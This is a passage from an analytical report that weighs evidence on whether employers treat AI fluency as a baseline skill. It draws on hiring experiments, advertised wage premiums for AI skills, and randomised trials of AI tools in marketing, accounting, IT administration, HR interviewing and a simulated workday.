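| Logistics | 9.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 | 18.0 |
| All | 8.8 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 13.4 |

Marketing stands out because AI skills more than doubled the interview rate, from 7% to 16%. But each percentage is based on only 100 applications, and if AI skills made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7.5% of the time, which is above the 5% that researchers usually accept. Only two differences in the table fall below that threshold, the positive replies in marketing (4.2%) and in engineering (2.3%), so none of the differences in HR, finance or IT is significant.

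IT applicants with AI skills got half as many interviews as those without. This probably doesn't mean that IT departments dislike AI skills, and the marketing figure is equally doubtful because it comes from a sample of the same size.

### Twelve chances to be wrong

The table contains twelve tests because the researchers compared two kinds of reply in six job functions. If AI skills made no difference, each test at the 5% threshold would still have a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive among the twelve would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). The chance of two or more significant results, as the study found, would be about 12%.

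The tests are not independent, because every interview invitation also counts as a positive reply. If the two measures always gave the same result, there would effectively be six tests, and the chance of at least one false positive would fall to 26%. The true figure is between 26% and 46%.

A common remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.4% for twelve tests and 0.8% for six. Neither the marketing nor the engineering result comes close to meeting these thresholds. *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), an economist's review in Sex, Drugs and Economics, also warns against reading much into either result for this reason.

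Of the four occupations relevant here, marketing is still the most plausible place to find a real effect, because its job advertisements now mention AI so often. The 2021 result justifies a larger test in marketing, but it doesn't give marketers good reason to expect twice as many interviews.

### Four graduates and 1,338 firms

A second experiment with real employers found a far larger effect. For *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects* (2024), Drydakis sent pairs of applications to 1,338 firms in England between August and December 2022. The applicants were real economics students from one university. The two students in each pair had the same sex, age, ethnicity and class of degree, but one had taken a module on AI in business and the other an ordinary business module.

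Firms invited 52% of the applicants with the AI module and 30% of those without it. Adjusted for occupation, firm size and application style, the difference was 22.7 percentage points. Applicants with the module were also invited for jobs with about 10% higher advertised hourly pay. Nearly all the benefit came from large firms. In small and medium-sized firms, the module raised the invitation rate by about 6 percentage points.

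That is limited evidence for the screening test because it comes from only four students, two men and two women. With 1,338 firms, the estimate is precise for those four people, but it doesn't show whether other graduates would get the same result. If one of the students came across better on paper for a reason unrelated to AI, every application in that student's name had the same advantage. Among firms that received the men's applications, 188 invited only the student with the AI module and 8 invited only his classmate, a much more lopsided result than in any comparison of equal candidates by Stephany and colleagues.

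Drydakis tried to rule this out with a pilot. In it, 85 HR and business managers rated the two kinds of application almost identically for business skills, analytical skills and overall quality, and identified the AI training as the difference that could attract employers. This makes a hidden advantage less likely, though the managers were not filling a vacancy.

About 8% of the vacancies were in accounting and 13% in marketing, but Drydakis did not report results by occupation. The module also taught machine learning with R, a programming language for statistics, and most of the applications went out before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. Employers were rewarding technical training, which differs from the fluency with AI tools they now ask of accountants.

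### Hypothetical choices and real replies

The conjoint experiment found an advantage of around 12 percentage points and the 2021 correspondence study found one of 1.5, but their baselines differ. Half of all candidates win in a forced choice, while only 7.3% of the 2021 applicants without AI skills got an interview. Converting the percentages to odds allows a rough comparison. A candidate who wins 62% of the time has odds of 62 to 38, or about 1.6 to 1. Multiplying the 2021 applicants' odds of an interview by 1.6 would raise their interview rate from 7.3% to about 11.4%, a gain of about 4 points, compared with the 1.5 points the study found.

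Firpo and colleagues calculated that their sample could reliably detect only gains of 4.2 points or more, so the study could have missed a preference in 2021 as strong as the one recruiters expressed in 2025. The findings of "no effect" and "8 to 15 points" are therefore less contradictory than they appear, although the most likely value in the 2021 data is still much lower than 4 points.

Evidence from the same project suggests caution about recruiters' hypothetical judgements. Firpo and colleagues showed the CVs to 771 people with hiring experience. Of these, 95% remembered which CV mentioned AI, and 57% agreed that the skills would significantly improve the candidate's work. They guessed that 31 of every 50 companies had invited the applicant with AI skills and that 29 had invited the one without. In fact, about 4 of every 50 had invited each applicant.

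The participants were therefore wrong by a factor of seven about how often employers invite applicants, but they were realistic in expecting AI skills to make only a small difference. They also rated applicants with AI skills slightly lower for social skills, at 3.74 out of 5 compared with 3.81. An employer hiring for a customer-facing job might count that against an applicant, though the gap is tiny.

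The four years between the experiments may matter more than the difference in their methods. In 2021, a finance assistant who knew machine learning had an unusual skill that the employer may have had no use for. By 2025, most of the recruiters in the conjoint experiment used AI tools themselves, and the CVs listed skills an ordinary office could use immediately. Stephany and colleagues expect the penalty for lacking AI skills to grow as more hiring managers use the tools. That is reasonable, but the two studies also differ in jobs, countries and seniority, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in their results is due to time.

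### Men, women and AI on a CV

Zehra Chatoo, founder of the consultancy Code For Good Now, showed 1,000 British adults a CV for a marketing job and told them the candidate had used AI to help write it. Half saw the name Emily Clarke and half saw James Clarke. Those who saw Emily's name were 22% more likely to question whether they could trust the candidate, and twice as likely to doubt her competence. One respondent thought James had "just needed a bit of help putting it together", while another thought Emily might lack the skill for the job because she could not write a CV.

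Pringle (2026), in *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman*, reported the sharpest contrast among Generation Z men. Their approval was 97% for James's CV and 76% for Emily's, and they were 3.5 times as likely to call Emily's weak. A representative sample of 1,000 adults would include only about a hundred such men, so around fifty would have judged each CV. The figures imply that some men gave an answer between approving a CV and calling it weak. Otherwise, 3% would have called James's weak and 24% Emily's, an eightfold difference.

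The test has more serious problems than its small subgroups. Chatoo published the relative differences without the underlying percentages, which are needed to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. If 20% of respondents questioned James's trustworthiness and 24% questioned Emily's, chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten, but if the figures were 50% and 61%, it would be very unlikely to do so. The respondents were members of the public, who may judge CVs differently from recruiters. Chatoo also sells a training programme on barriers to using AI, including the fear of being judged for it.

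The experiment could not have identified an AI penalty even with a perfect sample, because respondents were told that both candidates had used AI. They might have judged Emily more harshly without knowing this. Separating the effect of the name from the effect of AI use would take four versions, with each name appearing once with AI use and once without. The experiment also tested reactions to AI help in writing an application, whereas employers who ask for fluency want to know what the applicant can do with AI at work.

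Stephany and colleagues varied the candidate's sex and AI skills separately. Recruiters, 60% of whom were women, chose the woman more often than the man whether or not she had AI skills, and the benefit of those skills did not differ by sex. The Oxford Internet Institute's project summary, *Hire AI*, lists gender-related bias among the disadvantages that AI credentials can reduce, but this experiment found no bias against women. Drydakis's correspondence study found a larger gain from AI skills for men (27.1 points) than for women (18.5 points). However, it used only one pair of students of each sex, so the gap may come from differences between the individuals.

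Together, these tests are weak evidence that recruiters judge AI skills differently on a man's and a woman's CV. There is better evidence that women use AI less than men. Women in California reported using it less in a survey, Carnegie Endowment's *Mind the AI and Gender Gap* (2025). Chatoo's *The AI judgment penalty* puts women's adoption 20% below men's, and Pringle, citing Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School, puts it about 25% below.

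If fewer women than men can list AI skills, recruiters who reward those skills would interview a smaller share of female applicants, even if they treat men and women alike. The gap would be much larger if the employer required the skills than if it only mildly preferred them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants can list AI skills, and that listing them raises the chance of an interview from 7% to 11%. Men would then get interviews 8.6% of the time and women 8.2%. If the employer instead rejected everyone without AI skills, 40% of the men would remain eligible but only 30% of the women.

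### Does lacking AI skills cost applicants interviews?

In 2025, software engineers clearly passed the screening test and office assistants passed by a smaller margin, but only when recruiters had to choose between two people and had nothing at stake. With real vacancies, four students passed the test in 2022, while the broader 2021 study found no clear effect. There is no convincing evidence that applicants without AI skills miss out on interviews in accounting, HR or IT.

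Recruiters also did not treat a lack of AI skills as a reason to exclude applicants. They chose the candidate without AI skills in more than a third of the equal pairs, and in 2022 firms invited three in ten of the students without the AI module. This fits a preferred skill rather than a requirement like Ng's rule for engineers. However, these experiments measured responses to what a CV mentions. An employer such as Zapier, which tests applicants later in the process, might reject many people it had invited.

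A much larger trial could change this assessment. Cao and four colleagues (2026) registered *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, a plan to send 50,000 fictitious applications between February and August 2026 and count the callbacks. They don't appear to have published results yet, and the public registration doesn't specify the countries, the occupations or how the CVs would signal AI ability.

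If the researchers split the applications evenly between CVs with and without AI skills, and about 7% of employers replied, they could detect an overall difference in reply rates as small as roughly 0.6 percentage points. With 5,000 applications for a single occupation, such as accounting, they could detect a difference of about 2 points. A baseline requirement would produce a much bigger gap. If accountants without AI skills received only slightly fewer callbacks in 2026, that would be strong evidence that employers do not yet use AI skills to rule applicants out at the CV stage.

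## Pay for AI skills

If AI fluency were a baseline, accountants who had it would earn no more than comparable accountants without it. Most published estimates instead show that jobs asking for AI skills advertise higher pay, by a few per cent to more than 60%, and the best-known figures are rising. But the largest estimates compare AI jobs with very different work and give no separate figures for accounting, marketing, HR or IT operations.

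### How researchers estimate a premium

Most researchers use the pay stated in job advertisements. The simplest method is to compare average pay in advertisements with and without AI skills, but this overstates the premium when AI skills are more common in well-paid occupations. Suppose employers place 100 advertisements for data analysts at $100,000 and 300 for accountants at $70,000. AI skills appear in 45% of the first group and 6% of the second, in line with how often Indeed found AI mentioned in data and accounting jobs. Neither occupation pays extra for AI skills, yet the advertisements that ask for them average about $91,400 and the others about $74,900, an apparent premium of 22%.

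A regression avoids this by comparing advertisements that are alike in other respects:

log(pay) = a + b × AI + controls + error

Here AI is 1 if the advertisement lists an AI skill and 0 if it doesn't. The controls should include occupation, industry, education, experience, place and date. In the example above, a control for occupation would reduce b to zero, because pay is the same within each occupation.

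Economists use the logarithm of pay because a skill tends to raise pay by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. The coefficient b converts to a percentage premium as exp(b) − 1. If b is 0.20, the premium is 22.1%, or about $15,500 on a $70,000 job. The conversion makes little difference for small coefficients, but a b of 0.30 means a premium of 35%.

### What the estimates compare

The best-known figures come from PwC and from Lightcast, which published its estimate in July 2025. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) analysed about ten million US job advertisements from Lightcast's database. Glassdoor's *Conversation starter* compared pay within individual job titles, using advertisements from January to July 2025.

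| Estimate | Premium | Compared with advertisements that have no AI skills and the same | AI jobs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcast, 2025 | 28% | (no restriction) | Building and using AI |
| Castaneda and colleagues, US, end of 2025 | Almost 30% | Industry, education, experience, state and date | Building and using AI |
| PwC, 27 countries, 2025 | 62% | Sector | Building and using AI |
| PwC, UK, 2025 | 34.2% | Sector | About 92% using AI |
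| Glassdoor, business analysts, 2025 | 13% | Job title | Business analysts |

Lightcast found that job advertisements listing AI skills offer 28% higher pay than those that don't, a gap of nearly $18,000 a year. Some of that gap probably reflects differences in the kind of work, as in the invented example.

Castaneda and colleagues count an advertisement as an AI job if it lists any of 279 AI skills, so their figure covers machine learning engineers as well as marketers who use AI. The controls they list for the wage estimate don't include occupation, so the regression compares a bank's machine learning engineer with the bank's other staff of similar education and experience, including its accountants. They describe the premium as almost 30% and as approaching 0.3 on their graph. If 0.3 is the regression coefficient, the premium is closer to 35%.

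PwC calculated its 62% premium, up from 57% a year earlier, by splitting the advertisements in each sector into AI and non-AI jobs, taking the difference in pay, and averaging the results over 16 sectors. This method, described in the notes to its chart, is cruder than the comparison between similar roles that PwC says it made. The premium was 118% in consumer markets, probably because PwC compared retailers' data scientists with their shop assistants. In government it was 16%, perhaps because public pay scales leave less room for a premium.

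The UK wage premium for AI skills rose from 11% to 34.2% in a year. Only the premium tripled, although PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026) states that wages for workers with AI skills did. For every £100 that other jobs paid, jobs with AI skills went from paying £111 to £134.20, so their relative pay rose 21%.

Employers are unlikely to have raised pay for the same jobs by even 21% in one year. A change in the mix of jobs is more plausible, since AI advertisements grew by 61% that year and the new ones may have come from better-paid occupations. A shift towards jobs building AI can't explain the rise, because PwC's counts imply that developers' share of British AI advertisements fell from about 11% to 8% as user jobs grew three times as fast. The 34.2% is therefore mainly about people who use AI, though that group includes software engineers with coding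 agents.

Premiums are much smaller when researchers compare jobs with the same title. In Glassdoor's figures, product managers whose job advertisements mentioned AI got 15% more than those whose advertisements didn't, software engineers 10% more and data scientists 7% more. Machine learning engineers got 6% less, but nearly all of them work on AI, so a mention of it in the advertisement does little to distinguish one job from another. Glassdoor included job titles with as few as 50 AI advertisements, so the figures for individual titles are rough.

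Castaneda and colleagues cite British research that found the same pattern. The pay premium was about 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills, and 5.8% for digital skills among people in the same role.

### Marketing, HR, accounting and IT operations

PwC reports its premium by sector, and Castaneda and colleagues report theirs by firm size, so neither shows what an AI-fluent accountant earns. PwC's premium for British professional services, which include accountancy firms, is 36%, but the AI jobs that an accountancy firm advertises may be for data engineers or consultants.

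For accounting and finance, the closest figure is Glassdoor's 13% for business analysts, who study how a company works and recommend changes. These analysts are better paid than most bookkeepers and spend less time on the accounts, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

There is good evidence that employers want AI skills in marketing, but not on whether they pay more for them. Payscale's *AI skills are in demand, and employers are paying big bucks* lists marketing managers, marketing specialists and financial analysts among the occupations where employers most often ask for AI skills. That demand could come with a high premium if marketers with these skills are hard to find, or with none if most marketers now have them.

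In IT, Glassdoor found premiums of 7% for enterprise architects, who plan a company's systems, 6% for solutions engineers and 1% for data engineers. Systems administrators do more routine work than any of these, and there is no strong reason to expect their premium to be higher. The evidence is thinnest for HR, with no comparable job title to use as a guide.

A reasonable guess is that office staff in these fields earn between zero and 15% more if they have AI skills. Drydakis's experiment in England found 10% higher pay, which fits that range, though the students' AI training was technical.

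### Why advertised premiums run high

Only about 36% of the job advertisements that Castaneda and colleagues studied state pay. The share is almost the same for AI jobs and other jobs, which is reassuring, but employers who publish pay may still differ from those who don't. Advertised pay also excludes anything applicants negotiate.

Data on hiring premiums leaves out people who already have a job. Indeed's AI at Work Tracker 2026 found that 54% of workers in AI-exposed jobs in India reported stagnant or falling pay, according to IANS's *Over 50 pc AI-exposed workers see stagnant pay despite hiring premiums* (2026). People Matters' *New AI hires earn more while existing employees see little pay growth* takes this to mean that companies pay extra to recruit people with AI skills but don't reward staff who develop them. That may be true, but workers in AI-exposed jobs don't necessarily have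 AI skills. To show that fluency goes unrewarded, the tracker would have to compare staff with and without AI skills in the same company.

Firms that ask for AI skills may also pay everyone more. In the US data, 7% of advertisements from S&P 500 companies, the largest listed firms, asked for AI skills by the end of 2025, compared with about 3% from other firms. PwC found that pay also varies greatly within sectors. In the sectors most exposed to AI, staff costs per employee rose 24.4% between 2018 and 2025 across all companies, but 68% at the fifth of companies with the fastest productivity growth. If those companies place more of the AI advertisements, comparing pay within sectors will overstate the pay premium for AI skills.

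Comparing advertisements from the same employer helps separate the premium for AI skills from differences in employers' general pay. Castaneda and colleagues tried this for benefits such as parental leave, but most firms had too few AI jobs for the calculation to work. Earlier US research that they cite did find a pay premium within the same firm, so differences between employers don't explain all of it. However, that research dates from 2021, when AI skills mostly meant building models.

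Outside engineering, seniority is probably the biggest problem in comparing pay for jobs with and without AI skills. CXL's counts showed that job descriptions for marketing directors mention AI more often than those for less senior staff, so the marketing jobs that ask for AI skills include a larger share of directors. Controlling for experience helps, but Castaneda and colleagues sort experience into only four levels, and two jobs that both ask for eight years can differ a great deal in responsibility.

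AI jobs also require more non-AI skills. Stephany and colleagues attribute the pay premium of about 20% found in earlier research partly to scarcity and partly to how AI skills combine with other skills. A marketer who can analyse data, manage a budget and use AI might earn more mainly because of the data and budgeting skills.

All these biases except the omission of existing staff's pay could produce a measured premium even if employers placed no value on the skill. The true premium may still be above zero, but these biases make 62%, or even 30%, a poor estimate of what an accountant would gain by becoming fluent.

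### Pay in AI-exposed jobs

A different pay figure, from Indeed Hiring Lab, circulated widely in September 2026. Advertised pay in the US occupations most exposed to generative AI had risen about 46% since 2021, compared with 25% in the least exposed. Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026) reports that the Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, took this as a sign of strong competition for people with AI skills. The figures don't show that, because they group occupations by exposure to generative AI and don't measure workers' AI skills.

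Indeed Hiring Lab's *AI at Work Report 2025* (2025) rates how far generative AI could transform each of nearly 2,900 common work skills, then uses those ratings to rate the jobs that need the skills. PwC similarly rates how well ten kinds of AI application can perform 52 human abilities, then weights the ratings by how much each occupation relies on each ability. Lawyers score 0.974 on PwC's scale from 0 to 1. Neither method uses information about the people in the job.

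The September analysis therefore compares software development, IT support, marketing and banking with nursing, food service, cleaning and manufacturing. Pay could rise faster in the first group for many reasons. Four-Leaf's *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells interview coaching, describes how much the gap shrinks once Indeed accounts for some of these reasons. Indeed used difference-in-differences, which measures how much more pay rose in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release than the trend in other occupations would predict.

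| What the model holds constant | Extra pay growth in exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Mix of occupations | 5.7% |
| Job title | 4.7% |
| Mix of seniority within each occupation | 2.4% (not statistically significant) |

In occupations exposed to AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements that state a salary fell from 29% to 10% between 2021 and 2026, and the senior share rose from 22% to 47%. This change in mix would have raised average advertised pay even if no job had paid more. The shift in the least exposed occupations was about a third as large. Entry-level staff are also more often paid by the hour, and Indeed Hiring Lab finds that hourly pay is growing more slowly than salaried pay.

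Indeed warns that holding seniority constant may remove part of AI's effect on pay, because AI may be the reason employers now want fewer juniors. A fair estimate is that exposure has raised advertised pay by between zero and about 6%.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Indiana University's InContext article *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* also found that advertised pay had risen faster in AI-exposed occupations. But *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), which used a national household survey, found that AI's positive effect on wage growth weakened markedly after language models arrived. Both findings could be right, because advertised pay only benefits people who change jobs, and the same paper found that job-finding and job-switching rates had fallen more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption.

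### A scarce skill or a baseline?

The argument that AI skills are scarce rests on the pay premium and demand rising together, since a premium alone shows only that employers pay more. In the United States, the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from 1–1.5% before ChatGPT to nearly 3.5% at the end of 2025, while the adjusted premium climbed to almost 30%. If the supply of these skills had grown faster than demand, the premium should have fallen. It grew most in small and medium-sized firms, from 15–20% to nearly 30%. That could mean that small firms now compete for people they did not previously try to hire, though Castaneda and colleagues point out that AI jobs may differ more from a small firm's usual work.

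On this evidence, AI skills fail the pay test for a baseline and look more like a scarce or rewarded skill that can get people better-paid jobs. This conclusion is firmest for specialists. Castaneda and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that only about 1% of workers have specialised AI skills. Nobody has shown that people who can use a chat assistant well are equally rare.

A good counter-argument is that the average premium can rise even while basic skills lose theirs entirely. Suppose that in the first year 80% of AI jobs require basic skills and pay 10% extra, while 20% require advanced skills and pay 60% extra. The average premium is 20%. A year later, basic skills earn no premium, advanced skills earn 100% extra, and the split between basic and advanced jobs is 70 to 30. The average premium has risen to 30%, yet basic skills now meet the pay test for a baseline. Workday's report of falling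 demand for basic AI skills would fit this explanation, but it does not measure pay.

In Britain, some of the 34.2% pay premium for AI skills must go to jobs that use AI, not only to jobs that build it. Jobs that build AI make up about 8% of AI advertisements, so they would have to pay about five times as much as other jobs to account for the whole premium. This figure is approximate because it treats PwC's average over sectors as one pool. The counter-argument that only advanced skills earn the premium therefore fails in Britain if "advanced" means the skills of people who build AI.

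The remaining possibility is that the premium differs among AI users. PwC's user jobs include some that ask only for AI literacy and others that ask for applied AI skills, but PwC publishes only one overall premium. A marketer who automates campaign reports may earn considerably more than other marketers, while one who can only draft an email with ChatGPT earns the same as everyone else. In that case, literacy could already be a baseline requirement while fluency earns higher pay.

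Telling whether AI literacy is becoming a baseline or is still scarce would take about three years of data on advertised pay, split into literacy, applied skills and advanced skills, and compared within the same occupation, seniority and employer. As the share of advertisements asking for literacy grew, its pay premium would shrink towards zero if it were becoming a baseline and hold up if it were still scarce.

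Data from job advertisements would miss employers who expect AI literacy without mentioning it, and would not cover existing staff. Payroll records matched to a practical test of AI fluency could show whether fluent accountants earn more than equally experienced colleagues. The records would need to include pay from before the accountants learned to use AI, because the best-paid staff may also have been the first to try it. The advertisement data would be much easier to get. PwC already sorts AI skills into three tiers, so it could publish a pay premium for each.

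## Trials of AI tools in office work

An employer might pay more for an accountant who is fluent with AI tools because she gets more done. Researchers have run trials in marketing, product development and IT administration that give an AI tool to people chosen at random. Nearly all of these trials compare people who have the tool with people who don't, so they measure the average benefit of access across skilled and unskilled users, not the added benefit of fluency.

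An average saving can hide large differences in users' fluency. An average of 30% could mean that every user saved 30%, or that half saved 60% and the rest saved nothing.

### Trials that come closer to fluency

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports the trial closest to this question, a randomised experiment in which participants standing in for early-career office workers taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. The model improved average performance. "AI interaction competence", the ability to elicit, filter and verify a model's output, predicted who would gain, while university grades and prior knowledge did not. People with a lot of this competence gained far more than others, and those with little gained almost nothing or did worse than they would have without the model.

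This competence is nearly the same as AI tool fluency, so the experiment is good evidence that a fluency gap can exist. But Anand and Idan randomised only the tool, so the more competent users may also have been more patient or careful in ways that grades don't capture. The participants were also learning a subject, which is different from office work such as closing a month's accounts.

The study also found that the spread of results narrowed when participants received conceptual maps, which show how the ideas in a subject fit together. This weakens the case for screening, because an employer who gives new recruits a good template may get much of the benefit without hiring for the skill.

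Gomez-Ruiz (2025) registered a trial, *The use of AI in accounting tasks*, that assigns 240 accounting professionals to work with or without AI on simpler or more complex tasks and records their speed, their accuracy and the quality of their prompts. The trial was due to end in May 2026, but its registration contains no results. With 60 people in each of the four groups, it could reliably detect only fairly large differences between any two groups, of about half a standard deviation or more.

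### The first trials

In a 2023 trial, Noy and Zhang gave some professionals ChatGPT for writing tasks typical of mid-level office jobs. Those who had it finished 40% faster and their work was 18% higher in quality, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024). The weaker writers gained the most.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested consultants on 18 tasks that suited the model. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that work done with AI scored more than 40% higher in quality. Lower-skilled consultants improved by 43% and higher-skilled ones by 17%. But on a task outside the model's capability, consultants with AI reached the correct answer less often than those without it.

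That second result is more relevant to a fluency requirement, because fluency includes noticing plausible wrong answers. But the comparison was again between consultants with and without the tool, so it doesn't show that fluent consultants would have avoided the mistake. Models have also improved so much since 2023 that the same task might now be easy for them.

### Marketing and product development

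*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) describes an October 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only the human could submit an advertisement. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was human, though nearly everyone who worked with the agent had guessed.

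People with the agent made 50% more advertisements per worker than people in human pairs, counting each pair's output as split evenly between its two members. Judging by the totals, one person with the agent made about 5.8 advertisements, while two people together made about 7.7, so the agent replaced much but not all of the second person's work. Ju and Aral had no group of people working alone, so they could not measure how much the agent would add to a single marketer's output.

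A separate panel of 1,168 people rated the agent teams' text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images about 0.1 points lower. The agent teams' advertisements also resembled each other more. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or the time readers spent on the advertised report.

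In the same trial, participants working with an agent did better when their messages gave instructions and plans than when they made friendly conversation, although friendly conversation had helped the human pairs. The effect was small. Ju and Aral's estimates imply that someone who wrote only about the task would have made about half an advertisement more than someone who never did, and scored a third of a point higher on text. Most users fall between these extremes. Participants also chose how to write to the agent, so those who focused on the task may have been better at the work anyway.

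If fluency in advertising consists of this, a manager could explain most of it to a new recruit in a few minutes. But the participants were members of the public, and professional marketers may differ more in how well they judge the agent's drafts.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product development problems. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. The later journal version puts the sample at 791 and reports the same result.

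That finding is more useful to a manager deciding whether to add a second person to a project than to one choosing between two applicants, because both applicants would have the tool.

### Accountants

The best-known figures on accountants come from a study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, which was not a trial. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed the transactions of 79 small and medium-sized companies that used AI accounting software. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports that accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week, closed the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed records. But CFO Brew (2025) notes that the number of unique clients did not differ significantly, so the AI users may have served the same clients more often.

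The firms in *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2024) chose for themselves whether to use AI, as the researchers acknowledged when they registered the study. A well-organised firm is more likely both to adopt new software and to close its books early. The effect also seems too large to come from AI alone, because it equals almost all of the 7.6 days beyond the first two weeks of the month that the average accountant needed to close the books.

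Choi and Xie planned a randomised experiment in which 50 accountants would categorise transactions and reconcile accounts with AI and another 50 would do so without it. In a pilot, those with AI were faster and more accurate, which is encouraging but preliminary evidence.

The field data are more useful on how accountants handle the software's mistakes. The software shows a confidence level for each suggestion. According to Stanford's business school, senior accountants step in when that level drops, whereas juniors are more likely to accept suggestions the software has flagged as uncertain. The juniors gain less as a result. Experienced accountants also use AI more for categorising transactions and less for accruals, which are costs that belong to the current month even though the bill has not arrived. Both habits come from knowing which entries are likely to be wrong, though they look like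 fluency with the software.

A public-sector trial gives another reason to check figures. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), staff who used AI answered questions about documents 34% faster and 17% better. On a data task, their quality scores were 12% lower than those of staff without AI, and they saved no time. Much of an accountant's work is closer to the data task, although newer tools handle data better.

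### IT administrators

The randomised evidence is strongest in IT, where Microsoft researchers have tested the company's own products on administrators recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. In the larger trial, 181 people diagnosed sign-in failures and device problems in a simulated company. Half could use Security Copilot, an assistant that searches logs and settings and summarises what it finds.

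The group with the assistant averaged 6.97 out of 11, compared with 5.18 for the others, and Bono and Xu estimate that the assistant reduced the time taken by 30% at equal accuracy. The gain was largest on written answers, where the assistant's users included about two and a half times as many relevant facts. The scoring counted facts and ignored writing quality, which favours a tool that produces long summaries. The overall difference on multiple-choice questions was not significant.

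A second trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), tested an agent that proposes changes to conditional access policies, the rules for who may sign in to a company's systems and under what conditions. The 162 administrators in the trial were given four tasks, each worth up to one point.

| Task | Average score without the agent | Average score with it | Time saved at equal accuracy |
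|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two overlapping policies | 0.44 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Find missing security policies | 0.15 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Plan the gradual introduction of a policy | 0.72 | 0.85 | 37% |
| Add new users to the right policy | 0.49 | 0.76 | 45% |
| All four | 1.80 | 2.66 | 43% |

The gains are large, but many errors remain. The task of adding users was graded pass or fail, so a score of 0.76 means that about a quarter of participants with the agent failed. Participants could pass by naming the right policy and only half of the right users. Bono and colleagues did not measure whether people relied too much on the agent's suggestions.

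Administrators in the comparison groups could use any other AI tool, and in the first trial a quarter of them did, mostly ChatGPT. The trials therefore measured what a specialised product adds to whatever people already use. Participants benefited greatly from the specialised tools after only basic instructions, so an employer who buys such software has little reason to demand that applicants already know how to use AI.

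### AI interviewers and recruiters

In HR, the largest experiments concern job interviews, a task that AI takes over almost completely. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants were randomly assigned to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and asked its own follow-up questions. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

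Applicants the AI interviewed received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for the others. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. When given a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI. However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems.

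None of this depended on how well individual recruiters could use AI. The company set up the agent once, and recruiters still judged the applicants, although they gave more weight to a language test when the AI had done the interview. They had to understand AI well enough to interpret the agent's interviews, but they didn't need to know how to prompt it. A company that automates interviews may need a few fluent people to design the questions and look for errors, without needing the rest of HR to be more fluent than before.

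Employers might also use AI interviews to test for fluency. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) had 1,108 applicants for technical jobs complete an AI interview, then showed the report to only some of the recruiters. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen the report passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted by those who had and 29% of those shortlisted by the others. The margin of error for the difference is wide, from about 1 to 34 percentage points, and two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, which makes the interviewer.

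In a second experiment, about 21% of the applicants who finished the interview had listed a required skill but could show no knowledge of it. Applicants may exaggerate AI skills just as readily, which strengthens the case for a live task.

Such tests drive applicants away, however. Three-quarters of those whom Aka and colleagues invited to an AI interview never completed it. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found that asking applicants for technology jobs to record their answers without an interviewer reduced the share who continued by 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview. The best-qualified applicants were among those who gave up, and women were less likely than men to finish. The AI's scores predicted who would have a good job a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. An employer who adds a long fluency test might therefore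 judge the remaining applicants better but lose some of the best ones.

### A working day with an agent

The longest task in these trials was a simulated working day. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), 21 American business and finance professionals each worked eight of these days at fictional companies. They handled email, chat, calendars and files, while language models played their colleagues. The clock ran at eight times normal speed, so a day took up to an hour.

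On half of the days, participants had an assistant that used OpenAI's Astra 6 model and could send messages and change calendars on their behalf. A separate model checked whether they had done what the day required, such as informing the right colleague of a change. Participants passed 39.6% of these checks when working alone and 59.6% with the assistant. The share of days on which they passed every check rose from 6% to 24%. Of the 21 participants, 19 did better with the assistant.

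Across this and a companion study, participants said that the agent had done most or all of the work on 96 of 173 days. The strongest agent tested, a newer OpenAI model working alone, met 79.1% of the checks on the same days. The comparison is uneven because the assistant could not open spreadsheets and the participants were new to each company and short of time.

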